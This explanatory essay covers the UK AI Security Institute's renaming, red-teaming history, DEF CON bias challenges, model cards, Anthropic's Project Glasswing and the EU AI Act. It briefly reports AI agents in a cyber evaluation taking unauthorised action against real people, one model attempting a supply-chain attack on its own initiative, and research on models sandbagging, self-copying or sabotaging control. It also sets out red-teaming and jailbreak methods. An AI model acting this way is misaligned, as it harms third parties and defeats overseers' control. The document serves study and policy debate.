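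Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

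In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His department would deal with discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies, and through its work on AI assurance. But Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director later that year, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". These accounts conflict unless the institute had mostly not put its old remit into practice.

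### Two different objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the government dropping its AI institute's focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed after promising to tackle them through its AI institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would take on the work.

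The AI Now Institute's objection was about defence. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, warned that frontier models have security flaws and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this, but feared that officials would give the models superficial checks "under the banner of security" and then clear them for military use. She wanted the evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. She had some reason to worry, because the government's press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and the British institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

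Birtwistle asked for work on bias to continue, while Khlaaf doubted that the institute, despite its new name, would make anyone more secure. A bigger budget for testing hiring systems would have addressed his objection but not hers.

### What the institute published

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming. The posts cover tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, checks on safeguards, and work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. None of the posts mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The post closest to AI ethics is about whether people want AI systems to behave like humans.

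Kyle was therefore largely right about the institute's past work, though ministers had made the promises Birtwistle described. None of the roughly 70 posts since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary either. A test for bias inside a larger study could go unmentioned there, but a major research programme on discrimination would probably have shown up somewhere in almost 100 posts.

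*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, can be compared with the four areas of 2023.

| Area in 2023 | Nearest work in May 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities (help for attackers) | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Crime has its own team |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence | Bias and discrimination are gone |
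| System safety and security | Safeguard analysis | Little change |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | Much more detailed |

The lost promise still mattered because the institute was growing. The department had said in 2023 that the institute's early priorities would probably expand as it grew. In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, and it might reasonably have put off studying discrimination until it had more. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so it could have afforded a team on bias if ministers had still wanted one.

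### Societal research without discrimination

The institute kept studying AI's effects on society after it was renamed. Its Societal Resilience team, which the agenda describes as new for 2025, began with four subjects, according to the institute's *Navigating the uncharted*: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. A separate Human Influence team studies persuasion and manipulation. In December 2025 it published an experiment in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants on what makes AI persuasive, and it has also studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. Of the two social harms that ministers named at the launch in 2023, misinformation and bias, the institute has kept working only on misinformation.

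This work continued into 2026. In February the institute reported a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity. In April it published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and in June a test of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. An AI Security Institute job advert, online in May, used the heading from 2023 to describe a "Societal Impacts team". The 18 posts that followed, up to late October, were almost all about cyberattacks, oversight of AI agents, biology and evaluation methods. This period is too short to show that the institute has lost interest in AI's effects on society, particularly as several of its own tests had just gone wrong and needed explaining.

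In the earlier example of a chatbot that ranks job applicants, the institute's researchers might study whether managers trust its rankings too much, whether it manipulates applicants, or whether criminals could use it for fraud. Another part of government is responsible for examining whether it marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. The Fairness Innovation Challenge may produce good remedies, but funding remedies is different from testing a frontier model for bias before its public release.

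Some of the institute's grants came closer to AI ethics. In April 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, it announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, chosen from more than 300 applications. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes projects on AI risk training for union workers, on stopping vision models from working out where people are, and on "ethically informed" uses of AI in the public sector. The institute had opened the call in October 2024, so the grants are better evidence of its priorities under the old name. But it made the final choice of projects, and it didn't drop such work as soon as the name changed.

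### Alignment research under a security name

Safety research did much better. Kyle (2025) had left room for it in a February letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that risks might come not only from malicious people misusing models but "from the models themselves". The second kind of risk belongs to safety, which is usually distinguished from security by its focus on accidents rather than adversaries, but Kyle included it in the security institute's work.

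The agenda published that May contains a long programme on loss of control. Researchers would test whether models could copy themselves across the internet, hide their abilities during evaluations (known as sandbagging) or sabotage research meant to keep them under control. They would also study whether models were inclined to do such things.

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It offers researchers up to £1 million each. By February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million for its first 60 projects, in eight countries. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. Other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, and Australian and Canadian safety or research bodies. Buck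 Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is one of the fund's advisers.

The 20 grants on society's resilience to AI can't have cost more than £4 million, so the £27 million alignment fund is more than six times as large. The comparison exaggerates the institute's own preference for alignment, because outside backers paid part of the £27 million, but it's a fair measure of what researchers could apply for. An institute with "security" in its name offered a large new source of money to philosophers who wanted to study how AI systems learn human values, but not to sociologists who wanted to study discrimination by AI systems.

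In 2026 the institute's security testing produced a safety problem. During a routine evaluation of cyber skills, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The evaluation was meant to measure what a model could do for an attacker, but the institute then investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had on its own initiative attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Such an investigation takes knowledge of both hacking and alignment, so it makes little difference to this kind of work whether the institute's name says "safety" or "security".

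By the end of 2026 the prime minister was also discussing loss of control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

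In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost twice its usual annual funding.

### Boundary objects

The word "safety" could cover so much in 2023 partly because nobody had to agree on what it meant. Sociologists call such a term a boundary object, meaning that it is loose enough for different groups to use in their own ways but familiar enough to help them work together. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) applies the idea to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI.

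In Wang's reading, safety in the order covered civil rights, disruption to jobs, biological threats and foreigners training powerful models. A civil rights lawyer could support the order because it required officials to deal with discrimination, and a biologist because it required them to deal with engineered viruses. Neither had to persuade the other that safety really meant their own problem. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, used the same broad sense of safety at the British summit to challenge the focus on extinction. She asked whether an abusive partner's deepfake of a woman was not "existential" for her.

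Drafters can always add another section to an order, but a director with money for ten researchers can't hire ten experts on discrimination and ten on biological weapons, however broadly the founding document defines safety. Agreement on a word can also be fragile. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the civil rights lawyer and the biologist both lost the text they had shared.

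"Security" has since become a boundary object in Britain, a term that different groups share but interpret differently. An alignment researcher can take it to mean keeping humans in control of AI, a Home Office official to mean stopping criminals from getting help from AI, and a computer security specialist to mean preventing the theft of a model's weights. All three can work at the institute without agreeing on a definition. The word could also cover bias, since a person wrongly refused a job or a benefit is hardly secure, but ministers explicitly excluded it. The government has also kept using the word "safety". When Jade Leung, who had helped establish the institute, became its vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described her field as "AI safety and security".

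### The American institute and the summits

After Biden's order, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the national standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose name includes neither "safety" nor "security". It kept working with the British institute. The two had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That assessment doesn't show how much of the American institute's other safety research continued.

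The international summits changed names too. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say they think the summit titles and the two renamed institutes reflect a common shift, in which governments stopped presenting pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as their main concern. They add that each change had its own cause.

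This account describes reasonably well how governments talked about AI in 2025, but it is a poor guide to what the British institute did. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and ministers announced the new funding for the Alignment Project at the Impact Summit. Burnham now wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The titles are an even poorer guide to how ethics was treated. Bias and misinformation received less attention at the AI Safety Summit than in the institute's founding paper.

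### Shelter, exclusion or absorption

One explanation for the renaming is that it protected safety research. "Safety" had become an awkward word for a British government that wanted good relations with Washington, and "security" let the same people continue their work. The timing fits this explanation, since Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's agreement in the same week as the renaming, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. The British institute's research on loss of control also grew afterwards. But Kyle gave other reasons for the change, such as public expectations of what the institute should do, and nobody knows whether ministers would have cut the research under the old name. Alarming results from new models may have done more to protect it than the new name did.

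The claim that ethics lost its place has better evidence, though ethics had held that place mostly on paper. It lost a formal claim on the institute's future staff and early access to frontier models. There is no sign that money moved from research on bias to research on alignment, since the institute seems to have spent little on bias in the first place. The ministers' statements also don't suggest that safety researchers asked for the exclusion. Ethics and safety were competing for official priority, and ministers decided the outcome.

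There is some evidence for a third possibility, that national security absorbed both communities. The institute chooses risks partly by whether they threaten national security, Beaumont came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the agenda omits all details of the work on dual-use science, so outsiders see less of the defence work than of the rest. But national security was part of the plan from the start. In 2023 the department argued that only governments could run some evaluations, because those evaluations require access to very sensitive knowledge. The institute also pays academics in eight countries for open-ended alignment research and publishes studies of flattery by chatbots, which it would be unlikely to do if defence officials had taken it over.

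The focus on national security seems to have brought partners and a justification that ministers of both parties could accept, while safety researchers kept much of their agenda. Ethicists got less. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to adopt: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is "a force for good". Ethicists could use the second and third to demand audits for discrimination. But the announcement doesn't mention discrimination, and the institute that will draft the international standards still has instructions not to focus on it.

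## Red-teaming and model cards as borrowed practices

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute test a model's safeguards by trying to break them. This method, called red-teaming, came to AI from the military by way of computer security. AI ethics researchers designed the model card, a short statement of what a model is for and how well it works. AI companies now publish much longer documents of a similar kind that deal largely with catastrophic risks. To some extent, the people who borrowed these two practices have used them for different purposes than the originals.

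### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming from this game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) dates red-teaming to similar simulations in the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. A modern security team may attack the network, send staff fake emails and test the locks on the building.

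Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming became narrower when it was applied to AI. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. A red team working this way would ask whether a company needs a chatbot to rank job applicants at all. AI red teams more often receive a finished model and try to make it misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues would include ethicists, lawyers and specialists in the relevant field on the red team, and have it start work before the model is built.

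Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also think AI red teams examine too little, but their concern is the surrounding software. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the rest of the system for weaknesses. One team might therefore test the hiring chatbot with trick CVs while another tests the applicant database, and neither would notice an attack that combined weaknesses in both. They want the two kinds of team to merge. They discuss the objection that AI is too different from ordinary software for a merger to work, partly because many of its flaws can't be patched, and reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit.

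That answer is convincing where there is an attacker, but less so for discrimination, because a chatbot can mark down an applicant without being attacked. Sinha and colleagues also note that cyber red teams traditionally look for harm to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. A merged team that kept this habit might report a biased ranking only as a risk to the employer.

### Who attacks, and with what access

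Red teams start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access they have and what they want. Here are four threat models for the hiring chatbot.

| Who | Access | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant | Can submit a CV | To rank first |
| A thief | Has an employee's password | To copy other applicants' files |
| A manager | Can change the ranking criteria | To exclude older applicants without saying so |
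| The chatbot | Can edit job descriptions | To fill vacancies quickly, whatever the company intended |

Security researchers would immediately recognise the applicant and the thief. The manager fits AI ethics better, and the chatbot fits AI safety better. Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, to an employee who turns against the company, a threat security teams have long planned for.

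Microsoft's AI red team broadens red-teaming further. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarking and describe harms such as bias as pervasive but hard to measure. In a longer account of the same work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team may imitate a scammer or a typical user with no bad intentions, so a security exercise can also cover unfair treatment. But a red team that catches a chatbot marking down one woman's application because of her name has shown only that this can happen. Showing how often it happens requires testing a large sample of applications, as auditors in AI ethics do.

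### A 99% filter and 500 tries

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through. Someone who makes 500 independent tries fails every time with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

An attacker with 69 tries has a slightly better than even chance of getting past a filter that stops 99% of requests. If the filter stopped 99.9%, an attacker with 500 tries would still get through about 39% of the time. To keep that chance below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.998% of requests.

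The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is an idealisation, so the real risk can be lower or higher than it suggests. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same request, sending that request 500 times counts as one try. Or if the filter were perfect on 99 topics and useless on the hundredth, it would stop 99% of requests spread evenly across the topics, but someone interested in one of the 99 would never get through. Attackers can raise the risk by learning from each refusal. NIST, the American standards agency, stresses that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to a particular target. Attackers can also publish a method that works, and other people may then need only one try. The company can learn from the attempts too, and for instance close an account after ten suspicious requests.

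A public competition in the spring of 2025 illustrates the difference between average and worst-case results. According to Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran it with the British institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do 44 harmful things. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, which is less than 4% of the total but an average of 64 for each combination of model and harmful behaviour.

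### When a safer system is less secure

Qi and colleagues use this difference to explain why safety and security researchers can disagree about the same defence. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*) be the harm done when a model with settings *θ* receives the input *x*. A safety researcher who worries about accidents usually wants the settings that minimise the average harm,

E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)],

over the inputs that people are likely to send. A security researcher wants to minimise

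max *L*(*θ*, *x*)

over every input that an attacker could send. An accident that happens once in a million uses hardly affects the average, but an attacker who knows how to cause it can cause it every time.

The Future of Life Institute and "Stochastic Parrots" both recommended watermarks on AI-generated text. Most people who use a chatbot won't try to remove the mark, so it can help readers recognise machine-written text. But a determined forger can often remove it, so a security researcher may call the scheme broken. Both judgments can be correct. Legislators run into trouble if they adopt watermarks because the marks work for ordinary users, then rely on them against organised disinformation.

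Sometimes improving one result makes the other worse. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that training against attacks can make models cope less well with natural changes in their inputs, in addition to the loss of accuracy that Lin and colleagues warn about. A hiring chatbot trained to resist CVs written to trick it might therefore misjudge more of the honest but unusual ones. It is also a mistake to reject every defence that an expert can defeat, because some cheap ones would prevent many accidents.

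Qi and colleagues also describe how red-teaming, a method for finding a model's worst failures, partly became a way to collect examples for improving its average behavior. Developers collected harmful requests from red teams and trained their models to refuse them, which made the models safer on similar requests. But early red teams seldom used the stronger attacks familiar to security researchers, so a good refusal rate was a poor guide to how a model would fare against a determined adversary. Developers have good reason to use red-teaming this way, but they shouldn't cite the result as evidence that a model can withstand attack.

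### Hackers test for bias

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people joined a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They tested models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers were AI Village, which is part of DEF CON, and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, the latter led by Rumman Chowdhury. The White House science office sponsored the event.

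The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 tasks and link each one to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document about protecting people from harmful automated systems. They place 11 at least partly under algorithmic discrimination. In one task, participants had to get a model to claim that some group of people was less valuable than others. In another, they looked for a hidden credit card number. No task was specifically about biological weapons or loss of human control. The competition took its format from AI security and much of its content from AI ethics. Such joint work rarely appears in conference papers. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, none of the papers that bridge safety and ethics dealt with robustness.

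Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held conversations with the models, 17,469 in all according to the slides. They submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had completed a task, and ITPro Today reported how often the graders agreed.

| What participants tried to get from a model | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 1,668 | 76% |
| A made-up place | 1,069 | 61% |
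| False information about American law | 435 | 45% |
| Inconsistent answers from overcorrecting for a minority | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some group is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because people submitted only conversations that they thought had worked, and a participant could spend an hour on one of them. The organisers report that they accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, which is 42%, but they give the acceptance rate as 45.39%. They probably left some submissions ungraded.

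The task of extracting a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, more than any other. The three tasks most directly about demographic bias together attracted 1,684, less than a tenth of all conversations. Participants may have preferred a puzzle with a clear answer. It is easy to tell whether a model has revealed a number, but people can disagree about whether an answer relies on a stereotype. So even in a competition designed to find unfairness, participants can spend most of their effort on other problems.

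The most useful finding was about ordinary conversation. Well-known tricks mostly failed, and one failed in all 580 tries. Participants did better when they asked questions that contained a false assumption. One asked how Qatar being the largest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model accepted the false premise. A user who wasn't trying to attack the model could make the same mistake. Chowdhury concluded that companies and their critics should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about how chatbots confirm what users already believe.

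OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces a summary of the organisers' report, including its limits. The data did not identify which company's model produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had added extra filters, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. Employees of two of the companies, Cohere and Google, co-wrote the report, though it describes its analysis as independent.

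### Who the testing is for

Public red-teaming has aims beyond finding flaws. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) records wide support among AI ethics specialists for letting outsiders test models, but few large-scale attempts. A company's own testers decide which harms to look for and can keep the results private. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) studies how people adapt the method to generative AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* summarises two of its observations, that red-teaming can do more good while a system is still in development and that it can teach people about the limits of AI. Neither benefit is much use to a security team that only wants a list of flaws to fix before release.

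Singapore has applied red-teaming to a subject from AI ethics under the label of AI safety. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a challenge with Humane Intelligence in which participants from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, in English and in regional languages. IMDA titled its report the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. It held a second multilingual challenge in 2026. Borrowing the method from security seems to have broadened it, because people who speak a language well can find insults and stereotypes that an English-speaking security team would miss.

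Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* applies a mild form of the distraction argument to red-teaming. It accepts the need to stop determined attackers but objects to a constant emphasis on hypothetical worst cases. It also asks OpenAI to explain what it does with the flaws people report. Such an explanation would help all three communities, because finding a flaw achieves little if nobody fixes it.

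The organisers of the following year's DEF CON event tried to deal with this. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the event as less flashy and more procedural than the first. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They earned money by showing that the institute needed to change the model's documentation, for instance to make a hazard clear. The organisers had combined the bug bounty, which comes from computer security, with model documentation, a practice from AI ethics.

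### From two pages to 245

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that each released model come with a document of one or two pages. The paper was presented in January 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru co-wrote both this paper and the later "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The card was meant to complement datasheets, which describe the data used to train and test a model and are themselves borrowed from the electronics industry. The paper also pointed to medicine, where American regulators have required clinical trial results to be broken down by age, race and sex since 1998.

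Mitchell and colleagues called above all for results broken down by group, including combinations of groups. They illustrated the need with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination by sex or race. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, which left no jobs for Black women. Similarly, an AI model's poor accuracy for Black women can go unnoticed if its developer reports accuracy only for women and for Black people. In their sample model card for a smile detector, the program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

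Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. The table compares it with the nine headings of the original model card.

| Model card, 2019 | Mythos system card, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model details | Kept |
| Intended use | Kept, with use restricted to defensive cybersecurity |
| Factors that may affect performance, such as demographic groups | No equivalent for demographic groups; some results by language |
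| Metrics | Kept, test by test |
| Evaluation data | Kept for many tests, though some are private |
| Training data | A short description of sources and filtering |
| Results by group and combination of groups | Far more results, but none by demographic group |
| Ethical considerations | Spread over several subjects, such as crowd workers and users' wellbeing |
| Caveats and recommendations | Kept, mostly beside the results |
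| No equivalent | Tests for catastrophic risks, hacking and misalignment; an assessment of the model's own welfare |

The alignment assessment takes up about 90 pages, the welfare assessment nearly 40, and the evaluations under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks about 30. Bias gets roughly two pages in an appendix, which cover political even-handedness and a standard set of questions on which a stereotype might influence the answer. The model recognised every question that did not contain enough information to answer it. It answered 84.6% of the remaining questions correctly, down from 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges the decline, but readers cannot tell from the overall score whether the errors were concentrated in questions about, say, age, disability or religion.

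Anthropic put tests of ordinary conversation in the appendix because only a small number of organisations would use the model. A general-purpose model also does thousands of jobs, whereas a program that detects smiles does one, so no table could cover how each job affects every group. But some breakdowns are practical, since Anthropic did report how often the model responded safely to harmful requests in each of seven languages. The card shows that a detailed modern document can leave out the results that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most, though a single card from one company doesn't show an industry-wide decline in reporting on bias.

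The documents also have different readers. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for software developers, regulators and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making the model generally available, so most of the card's readers could not have used the model. The card is more useful to outside experts judging whether Anthropic assessed the dangers properly. A regulator can learn a lot from it, but a job applicant rejected by an automated system would find little in it to support a complaint.

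This new purpose is valuable. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Companies don't usually volunteer such information about a product. But a card still depends on the integrity of its creators, as Mitchell and colleagues warned, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

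Sometimes a community borrows another's vocabulary and little else. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) defines AI safety partly as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically and fairly. Cisco, which sells security products, turns this into a list of 25 categories of harmful content to watch for. The list can help a customer catch racist abuse, but it is much less likely to help them catch a hiring chatbot that writes politely to everyone while ranking people from one neighbourhood too low.

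### A model for defenders only

Anthropic first made Mythos Preview available to its own staff in February 2026. Before widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. Safety researchers were taking a precaution that security teams would take with an untrusted employee. The company then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

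On 7 April the company announced it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found several flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

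Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks did not require this restriction. The company judged those risks to be low and held the model back because of what ordinary attackers could do with it. Still, safety researchers had long wanted a company to restrict a dangerous model before anyone misused it, and this decision did that. It also gave security researchers a powerful tool before many attackers had it. Anthropic monitored for misuse with small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, a technique closely related to safety research on how models work. It did not block requests automatically, because the vetted partners needed to do work that would look suspicious from anyone else.

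By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Maintainers still have to fix each flaw and get users to install the update. In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

Project Glasswing is more clearly common ground for safety and security than for ethics. Fewer software flaws would protect hospital patients and bank customers as well as large companies, and few ethicists would object to that. They might still ask why one company should decide who gets such a tool first, especially when ten of the eleven outside launch partners were large American businesses. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. It also argued that the United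 States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a national security claim that many people who want safer browsers would dispute.

### An agenda for AI security

In July 2026, three months after the launch, security specialists and safety researchers published a joint list of priorities, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The contributors work at organisations such as RAND, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the AI security company Irregular and the safety lab Redwood Research.

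A strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems ranked first in importance, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. Much of the rest would be familiar to a safety researcher. The ten most important projects include limits on what AI agents may do and mathematical proofs that a system can't take certain dangerous actions. Among the most cost-effective is a threat model for AI systems that attack the computers they run on. It turns the safety community's worry about losing control of AI into a practical problem for a security team, which has to protect its assets from an adversary that already has inside access.

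The list also reflects who made it. Irregular sells red-teaming, and specifications for top-level red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for its influence. None of the ten projects ranked most important is about discrimination or the rights of people affected by AI. One of them could still help by making it easier to audit what AI agents do. A record kept to catch an intruder might also show a rejected applicant how the chatbot ranked her, if the company had to let her see it.

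## Which risks count in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the European Union, a statute called the AI Act determines which risks companies and officials must deal with, whereas British ministers could drop bias from their institute's remit with a press release. The act came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers discrimination by hiring software, loss of control over advanced models and the theft of those models. But legislators left one of its main terms, "systemic risk", open to interpretation. The experts who wrote a code of practice under the act had to decide what the term meant, and in March 2025 they took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

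### One law, three communities

The act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. These bans mostly reflect the concerns of AI ethics.

A second set of rules applies to "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A chatbot that ranks job applicants falls under them, and its developer's duties reflect concerns of all three communities. The developer must examine the training data for bias, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and resistant to manipulated inputs. Some organisations must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system, setting out whom it might harm, how, and what they would do about it. This applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, so a town hall that bought the chatbot would need an assessment, but most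 private employers would not.

The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose. The general-purpose model underneath a chatbot can serve almost any purpose, so the act has a separate chapter for such models. Every company that provides one must document it and have a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them, partly by attacking them, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models too, for instance because they have very many users.

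The Commission proposed the high-risk rules and the first bans in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Rights groups campaigned for more bans and for the rights assessment, and the European Parliament added both to its version in June 2023. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute, which agree on little else, both pressed for the law to cover general-purpose systems. The rules on systemic risk came last, in the final negotiations of late 2023. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) says the act's preamble takes its explanation of the term almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code, a G7 document of October 2023. Caroli had worked on the act for one of Parliament's lead negotiators. Safety and ethics groups could support the same chapter for different reasons, which lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement.

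### What makes a risk systemic

The act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to products built on it.

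On a narrow reading, the first condition excludes most discrimination. A crude program from 2015 could mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, so the risk isn't specific to the most capable models. Helping an amateur design a biological weapon fits the condition better, because weaker models can't do it.

The politicians who negotiated the act reject this reading. In March 2025 Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president for technology that the code's drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category, but once it does, they argue, its provider must assess every risk it poses to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They point to the act's preamble, which lists harmful bias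 and discrimination among its examples. They add that a code of practice can't narrow what legislators agreed, because EU law reserves essential choices for the legislature.

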